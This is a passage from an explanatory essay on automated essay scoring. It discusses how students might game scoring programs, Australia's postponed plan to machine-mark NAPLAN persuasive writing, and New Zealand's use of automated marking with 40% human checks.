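The Center for Assessment describes a task where a machine's limits may do no harm. Students read a table of facts about wind, solar, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel power, then choose one source and defend it using the facts. The program can't assess humour or symbolism, but the task isn't meant to reward them. It might even score more fairly than a reader who shares the student's opinions and overlooks a missing fact. This argument addresses only the qualities the program can't assess. A student might still get marks for listing facts without connecting them to a claim, so the scoring company would have to test for that too.

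The damage that gaming does also depends on what the scores are used for. A trick that every candidate uses doesn't stop a university from choosing the best writers, because their ranking stays the same. But if a country uses the test to track its pupils' writing from year to year, and all the pupils learn a trick that adds half a standard deviation to their marks, the average mark will rise by that much even though their writing hasn't improved.

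The critics' conclusion that gaming makes scores invalid is most convincing when a program relies on surface features, nobody checks its marks, and the result matters enough for people to pay for coaching. That doesn't make every use of the same program invalid. On a practice website, a student who fools the program doesn't gain admission or a certificate, but may come away with a false idea of good writing.

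### Australia's national writing test

Australia considered automated scoring for the writing task in the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy (NAPLAN), which tracks national standards. Pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 take the test each year. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA), which runs NAPLAN, began researching automated scoring in 2012 and published *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* in 2015.

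The main attraction of computer marking was speed. *Fact file* (2017), by the Australian broadcaster ABC's Fact Check, reported that schools would get results in three weeks instead of three months. A computer would mark the essays in 2018, and teachers would mark them too as a backup. If trials went well, computers would do most of the marking within a few years. The Armidale Express reported that in September 2017 the Education Council, a body of federal and state education ministers, had supported the 2018 plan in principle.

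The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, asked Perelman to respond, as he recounts in *Reports and media coverage*. His report called ACARA's evaluation "methodologically flawed" and "massively incomplete". According to the union's summary in *Opposition to NAPLAN Online and robot marking grows* (2017), he argued that programs detect only low-grade attributes of writing, that overseas evidence showed discrimination against some social groups, and that automated marking would encourage regressive teaching. He opposed even a combination of human and machine marking until further studies were complete.

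ACARA's Stanley Rabinowitz replied that a person would mark every essay. In The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*, he describes the computer's mark as a comparison, to prove that it could mark as reliably and validly as a human. This was a good answer to the worry about inflated scores in 2018, since pupils would also have had to impress a human marker. It didn't address later years, when humans might no longer mark the essays. Teaching could also have changed before then, because schools would have known the change in marking was coming. A comparison in the first year would have measured agreement on essays by pupils who had had little time to adapt.

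In December 2017 the Education Council decided against using automated scoring for NAPLAN writing for the time being, but it did not declare the scores invalid. Its chair, Susan Close, announced the decision the following month in a statement quoted in the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018). She said that further research would inform any change and that the council would decide. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* reported that ministers had listened to teachers' groups but had not ruled out returning to the idea. Cahill and colleagues describe the plan as "postponed indefinitely".

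ACARA released a second study in early 2018, after the decision. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program* (2018) found that machine and human marks were as reliable and consistent with each other as the marks of two independent sets of human markers. It also found that the scorer resisted attempts to manipulate the marking, which contradicts the claim that pupils could easily get marks without the skill. But a study carried out before launch can only test tricks that people already know, not what schools would teach after five years of seeing the program's marks.

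Pupils have less to gain from NAPLAN than candidates for a visa or a university place have from their tests. Schools may have more reason to coach, since ACARA (2025) says the results help governments and education authorities see how their approaches are working. If coaching gradually spread to every school, it would hardly affect the ranking but would create a false national trend. It was therefore reasonable to postpone fully automated marking. The case against the 2018 trial was weaker, because every essay would still have had a human mark. ACARA could have used the trial to measure gaming by showing some pupils how the scorer worked and comparing their human and machine marks with those of other pupils.

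There is no sign that ministers have reversed the decision. In June 2026 ACARA's website still listed both studies under *Research and development*. Writing results are still slower than the others. In March 2025 ACARA said schools would get full results from June, and preliminary results before then for everything except writing, which takes longer to mark. In 2026, after disappointing writing results, ministers were considering a return to pen and paper for Years 5, 7 and 9, according to The Educator's *Australia rethinks classroom screen time as scores slide*. That would make automated scoring harder, because someone would first have to convert the handwriting to text.

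By contrast, New Zealand's qualifications authority (NZQA) tried automated scoring on more than 36,000 writing assessments in 2024 and used it on more than 55,000 in May 2025, according to its *AI in assessment*. School News (2025) reports that human markers check 40% of the machine's marking, and quotes a claim that this combination produces a much higher agreement rate than two human markers do.

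How well these checks protect against gaming depends on how the authority chooses the 40%. If it chose at random, and the checkers always corrected an inflated mark, a trick worth one point would still gain an average of 0.6 points. On a pass-or-fail test, checking every essay near the pass mark would work better, because a human would then read the essay of every weak candidate who used a trick to get just above that mark.
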